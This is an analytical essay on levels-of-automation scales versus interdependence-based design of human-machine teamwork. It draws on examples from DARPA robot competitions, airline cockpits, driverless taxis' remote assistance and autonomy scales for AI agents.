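With these figures, the higher level lowers performance by 20 percentage points if controllers lack support, but by only 5 if they have it. An experimenter who compared only the 85% version with the 50% version might attribute the whole 35-point difference to the level. If the two columns were equal, only the level would predict performance, and the critics would have to explain why coordination made no difference.

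The 2014 analysis found no evidence that the type of display changed the trade-off, but it included too few experiments to conclude that displays don't matter. This line of research therefore includes little direct testing of the critics' main claim that dependence between people and machines explains performance better than the level of automation does.

In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* (2024), Cooke reports an experiment that comes closer to testing whether the level of automation predicts performance. Teams of three controlled a simulated drone to photograph targets. In some runs, part of a display stopped showing location information. In others, a supposed AI teammate, actually a person following instructions, misunderstood what its teammates told it.

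The teams coped with the broken display by changing how they coordinated. Members who had the missing information passed it to those who needed it. When the supposed AI failed, teams could overcome the failure only by repeating the request until it complied, and many gave up and went on to the next target without a photograph. Some participants blamed themselves, assuming that an AI must know the task better than they did.

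In coactive design terms, only the teams with the broken display had another source for what they needed. The teams with the failing teammate also had few ways to direct it. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the two failures affected different functions and people expected more from an AI than from a display. But it shows that what people can do about a failure depends on who else can supply what is missing, which is information an interdependence table records and a level of automation leaves out.

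Cooke would go further and measure the response of a whole system rather than of one operator. In a simulated space mission with several human teams, a rover and robots, her colleagues introduced emergencies such as an asteroid strike on the Moon. They recorded who was talking to whom and calculated the entropy of these patterns, which measures how varied and unpredictable they are. A sharp change in entropy marks when people reorganise to deal with the emergency. With similar measures for vehicle positions and heart rate, researchers can follow a disturbance as it spreads. They don't need to assign the system a level of automation, but they can't tell from these measures alone whether a reorganisation was a good one.

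Results from even a well-designed comparison may not carry over to daily use because of how experimenters produce failures. They usually make the automation fail at random a fixed number of times, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. Operators who work with a real system for years learn that it performs worse in fog or with a particular sensor, and they pay closer attention then. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the harm from failures that experienced operators could anticipate. They may also understate the harm from very rare failures, since few experiments last long enough for participants to stop expecting one.

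## Robots designed with interdependence analysis

Laboratory experiments usually compare existing systems. Supporters of interdependence analysis cite robots that they built with it and entered in public competitions as evidence that it also helps with design. The best-documented case is from the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, the first phase of a DARPA contest for disaster-response robots.

### The virtual competition

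Competitors wrote software for a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. In one task, the robot had to walk across mud, hills and debris. In another, it had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. In the third, it had to get into a car, drive past obstacles and get out again. Each team had five 30-minute runs at each task, and DARPA varied the details without telling the teams in advance. The operator worked remotely, with a delay of at least half a second. DARPA also limited the data that teams could send, to encourage autonomous robots.

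Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. The team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which used coactive design, came first with 52 of 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, and Johnson and colleagues attribute the team's score to the system's ability to recover. The team had also accepted a worse bandwidth score to involve the operator more closely, though the penalty turned out to be small.

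According to IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the team earned all 20 points for walking, 19 for the hose and 13 for driving. Most of the lost points came from the first two driving runs, in which the team had trouble getting the robot into the car and ready to drive.

### Dividing up the hose task

Johnson and colleagues describe picking up the hose in more detail than any other subtask. Four of the capacities in their interdependence table led to different design choices.

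| Capacity | Robot | Operator | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping balance while stepping | Able | Can add little, because of the delay | Make the walking software as reliable as possible |
| Recognising the hose | Unable | Finds it easy | Let the operator mark the hose; write no recognition software |
| Positioning the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Let either do it, with help from the other |
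| Checking the grasp | Unable | Able, with a suitable view | Give the operator that view |

The last choice required more than a video link because the robot's hand hides the hose from its camera during the grasp. The team built a 3D model of the surroundings that the operator could view from any angle. Operators changed this view an average of 34 times per hose run.

The operator marked the hose by dragging a virtual copy of it into the model, and the robot used the copy's position to plan its steps. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the copy no longer lined up with the sensor data. The operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the copy back into place. Operators made 34 such corrections, and Johnson and colleagues think some of the errors could have ruined a run.

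### Three versions of a script

The team first tried to fully automate grasping and lifting the hose. It recorded the commands from a successful attempt as a script and replayed them. This often failed. The robot couldn't check its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it.

In the second version, the script ran one step at a time, and the screen showed each action before the robot carried it out. The operator could now check the grasp. But if the hand was in the wrong place, the operator had to abandon the script and the team had to record a new one.

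The third version displayed each recorded command as if the operator had just entered it. The operator could let it run, change it, skip it or repeat an earlier one. The team also defined the movements relative to the object, so when the operator moved the virtual hose, the whole scripted grasp moved with it.

The second and third versions could both count as level 5 on the ten-level scale, because in each the computer proposes an action and the person lets it proceed. They differ in what the operator can do about a bad proposal. The second version would have met a specification that asked only for level 5, but the team found it inadequate.

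Operators used 50 scripts in the five hose runs, and half ran without intervention. On average, operators paused scripts nine times per run to check them and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, and the operators recovered every time by retrying, adjusting or using a different approach.

These recoveries were essential because each run used about ten scripts, and each script succeeded 84% of the time (8 failures in 50). If failures are independent, all ten scripts in a run would succeed about 17% of the time (0.84¹⁰). Without a way to recover, most runs would have failed even with the operators' corrections.

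Johnson and colleagues give figures only for the final version. Without failure counts for the first two, we can't calculate how much each change helped. The analysis identified checking the grasp as something only the operator could do. The table explains the failures well, but the team changed the script only after many of them had occurred.

### A control that operators hardly used

Operators usually moved the robot's arm by dragging a virtual arm to the desired position. The software calculated the required joint angles and coloured the virtual arm green if the real one could reach the position and red if it couldn't. John Carff, who later operated the team's physical robot, explains in *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition* that this let him preview a movement and check for collisions before approving it.

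In the hose runs, operators used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and set the joints individually for the other 1%. Johnson and colleagues report that without the ability to set joints individually, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

They don't describe what happened in those three runs, but a likely reason is that the software could not always find a usable set of joint angles. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report many such problems with the physical Atlas's original six-jointed arms in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* An operator who can move one joint at a time may still get the arm out of an awkward position. A designer who removed the least-used controls would have started with joint-by-joint control.

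Keeping every option has a drawback, however. Atkeson and colleagues, who worked on a rival team, found that operators on many teams wanted to control their robots at several levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch quickly between them. But they also found that operators on all of the top six teams in the finals made major errors. They therefore recommend showing operators as little information and as few choices as possible, and suggest that the ideal interface may be a green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. With only those two buttons, however, operators could not have saved the three hose runs. A designer could keep rarely used controls available but out of the way, and would then have to make sure that operators could find them under pressure.

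### The physical robots

The next phase, the trials in Miami in December 2013, used real robots and had eight tasks. The connection alternated between a good one and one with a tenth of the speed and a one-second delay. IHMC's team came second, although it skipped the driving task for lack of time and scored nothing on the ladder, which it had never practised. Its robot also fell during the valve task. The operators knew that squatting to turn the valves strained the robot's knees to their limit, but they forgot to make it stand up before walking, and a knee gave way.

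At the 2015 finals in Pomona, California, each team had two attempts to complete eight tasks within an hour. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that DARPA cut the connection to 9,600 bits per second, with occasional one-second bursts of faster data, once a robot was indoors. IHMC's robot scored seven points on the first day and fell twice. It first fell when the operators ordered a steep step down without the settings they normally used for such steps. The second fall had several causes, including haste and a programming error. On the second day the team went more slowly, completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and finished second to KAIST of South Korea. Only three teams completed all eight tasks, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*.

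By then the team had also arranged for people to support one another. One person operated the robot, a co-pilot kept a checklist of mistakes from practice runs, and two others planned the run. IHMC reports that a co-pilot can prevent many failures, but gives no figures.

The time limit also led the team to automate more, such as by using computer vision to help the operator find objects. After the finals, the team built longer automatic behaviours that show the operator the robot's planned actions. An operator who notices a misplaced footstep can pause the robot, move that footstep and let the robot continue. A single scale of autonomy describes this arrangement poorly, because the operator takes over one decision about one footstep while the robot still does all the balancing. The Robot Report, however, described the team's system at the finals as a "sliding scale of autonomy".

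### Other explanations for the results

These cases show that a team can use coactive design on a hard problem with a deadline, and how the method guides choices. They can't show how many of the 13 points between first and second place in 2013 came from the method.

Operator training is one rival explanation for IHMC's success. Anyone on the team could try out as an operator, but had to earn full points reliably over many practice runs and qualify again whenever the software changed. The team built extra courses with steeper hills and stickier mud, and each operator specialised in one task. IHMC credits its perfect walking score to this practice, the walking software and a display that marked risky footsteps. The team also designed its software so that a failure in one tool would not make the whole robot fail and the team could restart parts of it without problems. IHMC calls this "a major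 reason for our success". In one hose run, the operator's interface crashed, but the team still earned full points.

Differences in hardware make the results of the finals harder to interpret. Atkeson and colleagues found that robots combining legs with wheels or tracks did very well on flat floors with light debris. KAIST's winning robot and Carnegie Mellon University's third-placed robot were both of this kind, while IHMC's had only legs.

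Other teams reached similar divisions of work. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, Carnegie Mellon's team leader said that the robot and the human each did what they were good at. *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks* (Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that let a team of operators share the valve task with a robot over an unreliable connection. These examples support combining human and robot abilities, but they also suggest that designers can arrive at this approach without an interdependence table.

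The people who invented the method also helped to build the robot's software and wrote the accounts of its success. A 2014 essay by Johnson, Bradshaw and others, *Seven Cardinal Virtues for Human-Machine Teamwork*, presents the decision to have a person drive as a considered choice. IHMC's 2017 account says that the team wrote two autonomous driving programs and abandoned them because of time constraints and flaws in the simulated physics. Both explanations can be true, but the overlap in roles matters because people describing their own work can easily present a forced decision as a principled one in hindsight.

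Outside evidence is more relevant to the general idea of coactive design than to the method. In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) compared how teams interacted with their robots against their task attempts, times and critical incidents. Better performance was associated with a combination of features, including displays that merged data from several sensors and a balance between the operator's and the robot's capabilities. This agrees with coactive design, but it is a correlation among teams that also differed in hardware, software and training.

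Independent applications of the full method with measured results are hard to find. NASA used IHMC's control software on its Valkyrie robot, but this is evidence for the software, not the table. The evaluation by Centeio Jorge and colleagues, one of whom helped develop the method, involved no working robot. IHMC's own experiments were also limited. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the competition schedule left little time for extensive experiments.

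### A comparison that would isolate the method

In a fair test, experimenters would give many design teams the same robot, walking software, basic interface and amount of time. They would randomly assign half the teams to coactive design and half to another method, such as ordinary task analysis followed by choosing a level of automation, with equal training in each. After equal practice, operators who had not worked on any of the designs would use the finished systems on tasks the designers had not seen. Some tasks would include surprises, such as a hose slipping from the robot's hand. The experimenters would record completed tasks, times, operator errors and recoveries.

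Such a test would be expensive because each design team, rather than each run, counts as one observation. With ten teams per method, a difference would have to be at least about 1.3 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is still large, would take 26 teams per method, or 52 in total. That is twice as many as qualified for the Virtual Robotics Challenge.

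A cheaper experiment could compare the three versions of the hose script by having the same operators use all three, in random order, on the same robot. It would measure how much it helps to let an operator see and correct each step, but not whether designers need an interdependence table to think of allowing this.

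## Levels in operation: cockpits, drilling, driverless taxis and AI agents

Several airlines based their rules for pilots on fixed levels of automation, used those rules for a while, and then dropped the levels. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) reported this in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The group's 34 members came from aircraft makers, airlines, a pilots' union, universities and the FAA.

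### Airlines that gave up their levels

Pilots of a modern airliner can switch several kinds of automation on and off. The autopilot steers, the autothrottle sets engine thrust, the flight director displays steering cues that a pilot can follow by hand, and the flight management system stores the planned route. Airline policies originally arranged these features in a simple hierarchy and prescribed its use rigidly. After training and flying with the hierarchy, several airlines concluded that the features had no such order, because pilots select them independently and in different combinations. These airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suits the situation.

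If each of the four features were either on or off, there would be 16 combinations. A ladder that adds one feature at a time includes only five of them. Pilots have no use for some of the other 11, but others are sensible. One pilot may steer by hand while the autothrottle controls the speed, and another may set the thrust by hand while the autopilot steers, but neither aircraft is at a higher level than the other.

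A one-dimensional scale also implies that pilots in trouble should move to a lower level of automation. Some airlines told pilots who were confused about the automation to turn all of it off until they had sorted the situation out. The working group thought this might be too simple. In some aircraft it may be better to disengage the autopilot but leave the automatic thrust on, so that the pilot has only one job to take over.

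Workload didn't track the level of automation either. Pilots described long quiet periods in highly automated aircraft, but the same equipment could add work when air traffic control changed the plan, such as by assigning a new runway. One airline had its pilots fly precision approaches by hand, using a head-up display, even when the automation could have handled the landing. The airline found them more involved in the approach and readier to fly a complicated go-around (an abandoned landing) by hand.

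Instructors told the working group that airline pilots had come to depend, unnoticed, on the system that warns them of nearby traffic. In its full mode, the system also tells pilots how to avoid that traffic. During one simulator exercise, the engine-failure procedure required crews to switch to a mode that only points out the traffic. If the system was still in that mode when a later exercise produced a conflict with another aircraft, crews commonly took no avoiding action, even when they could have seen the other aircraft. The instructors believed that training had taught pilots to wait for the automatic instruction. The designers had meant the warning as a backup to the pilots' own lookout, but these crews had come to rely on it as their main defence.

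All this is expert testimony. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group drew its finding about levels from interviews and other references, and it calls the interview material subjective. It doesn't count or name the "several" airlines or compare their safety before and after the change. The group also wasn't entirely independent of the critics, since David Woods, a co-author of the 2013 essay on the myths of autonomy, was a member. But the airlines had no obvious reason to invent the difficulty, and they had paid for the policies they abandoned.

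Other airlines kept a rule that pilots should use the highest level of automation possible in the circumstances. Policies differed markedly even between airlines that flew the same type of aircraft and had the same manufacturer's guidance, and the working group concluded that no single policy would be best for all of them. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, later summarized the finding. It said that policies at the time had focused on the automated systems, or on specified levels, when they should have treated automation as a tool for managing the aircraft's path. The committee's summary adds no evidence beyond that from 2013.

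### A show of hands among drilling engineers

Testimony from the oil industry gives levels of automation even less support. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a workshop on drilling automation that the Society of Petroleum Engineers held in September 2014. Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, presented the 1978 scale and Endsley and Kaber's 1999 scale. The society's drilling automation group had been reviewing the idea of levels over its previous five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anybody in the room was finding it useful, and nobody said yes.

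Jamieson, who was in the audience, was so surprised that he stood up to ask whether he had understood correctly. Chapman replied that the group considered levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

Nobody recorded how many people were in the room, and silence after a speaker's question can mean many things. The account is also one critic's recollection, published about four years later in an article against levels. PetroWiki, the petroleum engineers' own reference site, offers a scale with eight levels, so someone in the industry thought a scale was useful. The most useful detail in the story is that the engineers had spent some time on the idea in earlier meetings before they gave this answer.

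Jamieson and Skraaning report a similar difficulty from their work in the process industries. A plant has protection systems, controllers, scripts and other routines, all connected and all automatic to some extent. Assigning the whole arrangement to a level is, in their words, "a speculative endeavour".

### Level 2 and the fatal crashes

Airlines can retrain their pilots when a policy turns out badly, but carmakers sell to people without such training. Canellas and Haga argue in *Unsafe At Any Level* that the SAE levels have contributed to deaths on the road. They wrote after six fatal crashes of automated vehicles, five involving Teslas at Level 2 and one involving an Uber test car. Their main case is the crash that killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Tesla responded that the crash could only have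 happened because Huang was not paying attention.

Canellas and Haga call the design behind such crashes "leftover allocation". Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the driver. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road and the automation, judge when the automation is suitable, and take over the whole task at once when it isn't. People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, as researchers knew by the 1950s. A driver who only watches also loses track of the situation, and over time may lose the skill needed to rescue it.

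In a thought experiment from one critique, you share a job with another person, and only that person has the instructions. They may stop at any point without warning, and you must then finish the job immediately. If it fails, you are entirely at fault. The level of automation specifies who does what, but not how the two of you are supposed to work together.

A court can hold a designer liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between a kind of accident and a precaution that the designer failed to take. Canellas and Haga think seventy years of research on supervision had established such a link. They conclude that the crashes were foreseeable and that the drivers were not solely to blame.

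The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, agreed with much of this. In its 2020 report on the Mountain View crash, it found that Tesla's Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations. Huang did not react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too heavily on Autopilot. The NTSB also criticised Tesla's method of checking that drivers were engaged as ineffective. After another fatal Tesla crash, at Delray Beach in Florida, it faulted the company for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. It also faulted NHTSA, the road safety regulator, for having no way to verify that carmakers built in such limits. In the Uber case, it blamed the test driver for being distracted by a phone, and Uber for assessing risks poorly and not supervising its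 test drivers closely enough.

So the investigators' findings support the argument that these designs required too much of drivers and did too little to keep them attentive, but not the further claim that the levels led to the designs. None of the three probable-cause findings lists the levels as a cause. The Delray Beach finding mentions Level 2, but only to identify the vehicles whose safeguards NHTSA had no method of verifying. Canellas and Haga cite no document or engineer to show that a carmaker chose its design because of the levels. Engineers had also been leaving human operators the tasks that were hard to automate for decades before SAE published its levels.

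The levels might plausibly have influenced companies through state regulation. Canellas and Haga note that Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation. A company that wanted to sell an ambitious system therefore had a reason to keep the driver responsible on paper, even if the driver had little left to do. Showing that companies acted for this reason would take evidence from inside them.

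The NTSB's findings better fit a more modest criticism, that a car's level does not reflect the precautions whose absence the investigators faulted. A Level 2 car that monitors the driver's eyes and disables automated steering on unsuitable roads is at the same level as one that does neither.

### What remote staff do for driverless vehicles

Level 4 automation should leave no tasks for a human driver, since the system does the driving and brings the vehicle to safety if something goes wrong, but people still help. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run or test automated vehicles and asked what their remote staff do. All seven replied, including Aurora (2026), whose driverless trucks carry freight, and Waymo, which runs the largest US driverless taxi service. Five of the replies describe quite different jobs.

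| Company | Usual work of remote staff | Direct control of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve choices that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour | None |
| Tesla | Advise, change the vehicle's path, move it a short way forwards or back | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
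| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths around obstacles | None in service; a tool to move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, used only in training |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, assess a scene, suggest a path | None |

In its letter, Waymo stresses the difference between advising a car and controlling it. The car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, keeps driving itself while it waits, and may reject the advice it gets. Remote staff do not watch the cars continuously. The simplest requests are to check whether a passenger is still in the car or has left a mess, and the hardest are for help with routes around a blockage. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. For example, the NTSB reports that after a Waymo hit a child on foot in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and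 later gave the car directions to move to the curb.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would mislead, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before a person answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to the share of sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan. The senator asked for that figure too, and Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

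Waymo's staffing figures don't show how often agents answer requests from its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43. The fleet gave over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per agent-hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never rested, they could give three or four answers per ride, but the figures are also consistent with agents being idle nearly all day. Waymo says only that a typical exchange lasts seconds and that requests per mile have fallen.

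Senator Markey's staff worried about the transmission delay between car and agent, which averaged about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way. They cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. When an agent advises a car that drives itself, the transmission delay is a small part of the wait. Most of the wait passes while the agent picks up the request, looks at the scene and decides, and the quality of the decision can matter more than its speed.

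### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The law requires traffic in both directions to wait. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first oncoming vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

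The car acted correctly at first and would have continued to do so if nobody had been there to advise it. Formally, the agent controlled nothing, because the car did all the steering and braking and could reject the answer. Yet the answer decided whether the car moved. Markey's staff reasonably conclude that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore unsafe advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it has much less information for checking an answer about something it could not make out.

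Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to correct their behaviour around school buses. It measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and decertifies them after a mistake until they have retrained. TÜV SÜD, an outside body, audited the whole programme in 2025 and confirmed that Waymo's practices conform to the industry's guidance and that its agents assist the cars but do not drive them. Waymo has not published how often its agents are wrong.

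Fong's 2001 robot vehicle sent its operator the same kind of yes-or-no question, and an interdependence table for the Austin car would look much like the robot's. The car is unreliable at recognising the signals, and the supporter proved unreliable too. A designer who marked both cells yellow might have required a second check before a "No" could release a car that had stopped for a bus.

### The San Francisco power cut

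Fong's robot acted on its own if no answer came in time, but in some situations Waymo's cars did not, and this caused trouble across San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may first request confirmation that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually suspended service in the area and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

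Waymo gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated for some time in the affected area. They crossed dark signals more than 7,000 times, an average of eight or nine each. Waymo also stated in the filing that the cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request. This seems to conflict with the letter to Senator Markey, which describes the car as still making its own decisions and usually answering its own question. Both accounts can be true if only some kinds of request block the car, in which case a regulator needs to hear about those kinds.

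The backlog also affected people who were not Waymo's customers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a San Francisco emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. At a public hearing in March, a city official said dispatchers had called the line 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, records that Waymo told the hearing the hotline was slow because of the same surge that had delayed responses to its cars.

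How much harm followed is uncertain. At a regulator's conference in January, a Waymo representative said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a filing, San Francisco's emergency agencies counted three events in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response, but added that their records could not give a complete picture.

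All of these cars were at Level 4 both before and during the power cut. The level describes a single vehicle, but the weakness was that hundreds of vehicles depended on the same small staff, and one event made them all need help at once. The resulting wait can be estimated in advance from the rate of requests and the number of staff. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some of the stranded taxis were also blocking others, so somebody had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

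A car that stops in the road until a person replies may also fail Level 4's requirement that it bring itself to safety. Stopping is usually safer than driving into a junction blind, but it is not safe when the car blocks a fire engine behind it.

Waymo responded by making its cars less dependent on remote staff. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it now sends the cars information about regional outages. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* quotes a Waymo director as saying that the cars no longer need to contact remote staff about dark lights during such an outage. This clears the queue, but it also removes a human check at junctions where the company once thought one was needed. Zoox says in its letter to the senator that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out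 of service if necessary. This keeps the human check but reduces the number of rides Zoox can offer.

California's motor vehicle department later barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, starting November 11, 2026, after three drove into a construction closure and another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets but kept carrying passengers on surface streets, with more than half a million trips a week. The regulator restricted where the cars may drive, which is part of their operational design domain, without changing their level of automation. It could do so because the SAE scheme separates the two, which is a point in the scheme's favour.

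### Scales and profiles for AI agents

The same questions apply to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks in many steps, for instance by searching the web, editing files or running other programs. Developers have to decide when an agent should stop and ask a person.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels and name each after the role of the user.

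| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together, and hand tasks back and forth |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs consent |
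| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone; the user can watch and can shut it down |

The scale avoids two faults that critics found in older ones. It describes the human's job, which the short version of the 1978 list had dropped. It also treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent may still work at level 1. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating the level at which an agent may operate. A business could learn from such a certificate how much attention its staff would need to give the agent, but little about the damage the agent could do while unattended.

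In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe an agent by four properties: autonomy, or how far it acts without outside direction; efficacy, its power to affect its surroundings; goal complexity; and generality, the range of tasks it can handle. Each property has its own gradations, and together they make a profile. A chess program and a driverless taxi can both work without a person, but their profiles differ in efficacy because only the taxi can injure someone.

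The profile is clearly the better tool for a regulator deciding which agents deserve scrutiny, but it helps less with designing supervision. Three of its four properties describe the agent's abilities and reach. Only the fourth, autonomy, involves the user, and it is still a single scale. Two agents with identical profiles may differ in whether the user can see what they are doing or stop them halfway through.

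### Do people who approve less also interrupt less?

On a scale such as Feng's, a user who stops approving each action moves up towards the observer's role and should presumably step in less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on this from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code normally asks for approval before it takes an action such as changing a file, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. New users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, while users with long experience did so in over 40% of theirs.

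Experienced users, as a group, approved less in advance but interrupted the agent more often. They interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for newer users, where a turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong.

That is plausible, and it agrees with what airlines and robot operators found about combining controls freely. These users are hard to place on Feng's scale. They no longer act as approvers, but an observer who regularly interrupts to redirect the work behaves more like a collaborator.

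The figures don't prove that switching off approvals makes users interrupt more. They come from groups with different amounts of experience, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. People who disliked the agent may also have left before becoming experienced. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting anything. The comparison also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action, because an agent that doesn't have to ask can do more in each turn. Suppose, for illustration, that turns average 4 actions for new users and 10 for experienced users. The new users' five interruptions per 100 turns would then be 1.25 per 100 actions, and the experienced users' nine would be 0.9, so experienced users would interrupt more per turn but less per action.

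In the same study, however, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People step in less when the agent makes fewer mistakes, whatever the approval setting. The interruption rate therefore depends on both the user's vigilance and the agent's competence, and a low rate is reassuring only if the user was monitoring the agent.

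The agent's questions give the user a separate form of control, which the approval setting doesn't capture. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These pauses are useful when the agent recognises that it is uncertain and the user is there to reply. If the user has turned on automatic approval and left, the work waits until they return and answer.

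## The SAE levels: what the standard says and what drivers understand

Drivers see the SAE levels in advertisements and news reports, usually as a single number next to a car's name. J3016, the standard that defines the levels, includes several caveats about that number, but few drivers read them. Criticism of the levels is therefore directed partly at the standard itself and partly at people who ignore its caveats.

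### What a level means in J3016

Under the SAE standard, the manufacturer chooses a feature's level. The level describes how the manufacturer intends the feature and its user to divide the driving, and SAE holds that no set of tests could establish it conclusively. Poor performance on the road therefore doesn't automatically change the level. A Level 5 feature that encounters a road it can't handle remains Level 5, and a person who falls asleep in the driver's seat at Level 3 is still responsible for taking over on request.

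This is a reasonable rule for a vocabulary, because a driver who neglects a duty still has it. But it means that the manufacturer states the level, and a regulator cannot verify it by driving the car. Instructions to the user also help determine the roles, so a company that wanted to avoid formal state regulation could keep a very capable system at Level 2 by telling the driver to watch the road.

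An SAE level describes a feature, so one car can have features at several levels. In SAE's example, the same car offers Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 automated parking. Calling it "a Level 4 car" would be dangerously wrong on the highway, because only the parking feature is Level 4.

SAE also describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only names. It denies that a higher level is better, more sophisticated or later to reach the market. Driverless airport shuttles, for example, have run at Level 4 on enclosed courses for decades, and they are much easier to build than a Level 3 feature that has to cope with mixed traffic and bad weather.

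Calling the SAE levels "nominal" still goes too far, because they have an order. At each step from Level 0 to Level 5, the system gains a task or a wider domain and loses nothing, which makes the order more consistent than in the ten-level scale. The levels rank how much of the driving the manufacturer assigns to the system, but people tend to misread them as a ranking of merit.

The levels form a tidy order partly because SAE simplified them. How the driver and the system divide the driving is independent of the conditions in which they do it, and SAE acknowledges that it "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 must therefore give both its level and its operational design domain.

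J3016 also prohibits fractional levels such as "Level 2.5", because they blur the division of roles. Companies get around this with the label "L2+". *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of the standard and its critics, reproduces advertisements for "L2+" systems from the suppliers ZF and Mobileye. The label usually refers to systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still require them to watch the road, as any Level 2 system does. The plus sign, however, suggests that these systems are most of the way to Level 3.

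J3016 advises against using the word "control". SAE warns that it has different meanings in engineering, law and ordinary speech, and that saying a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the person has lost all authority over the car. Using an SAE level to measure how much control a person keeps therefore goes against SAE's advice.

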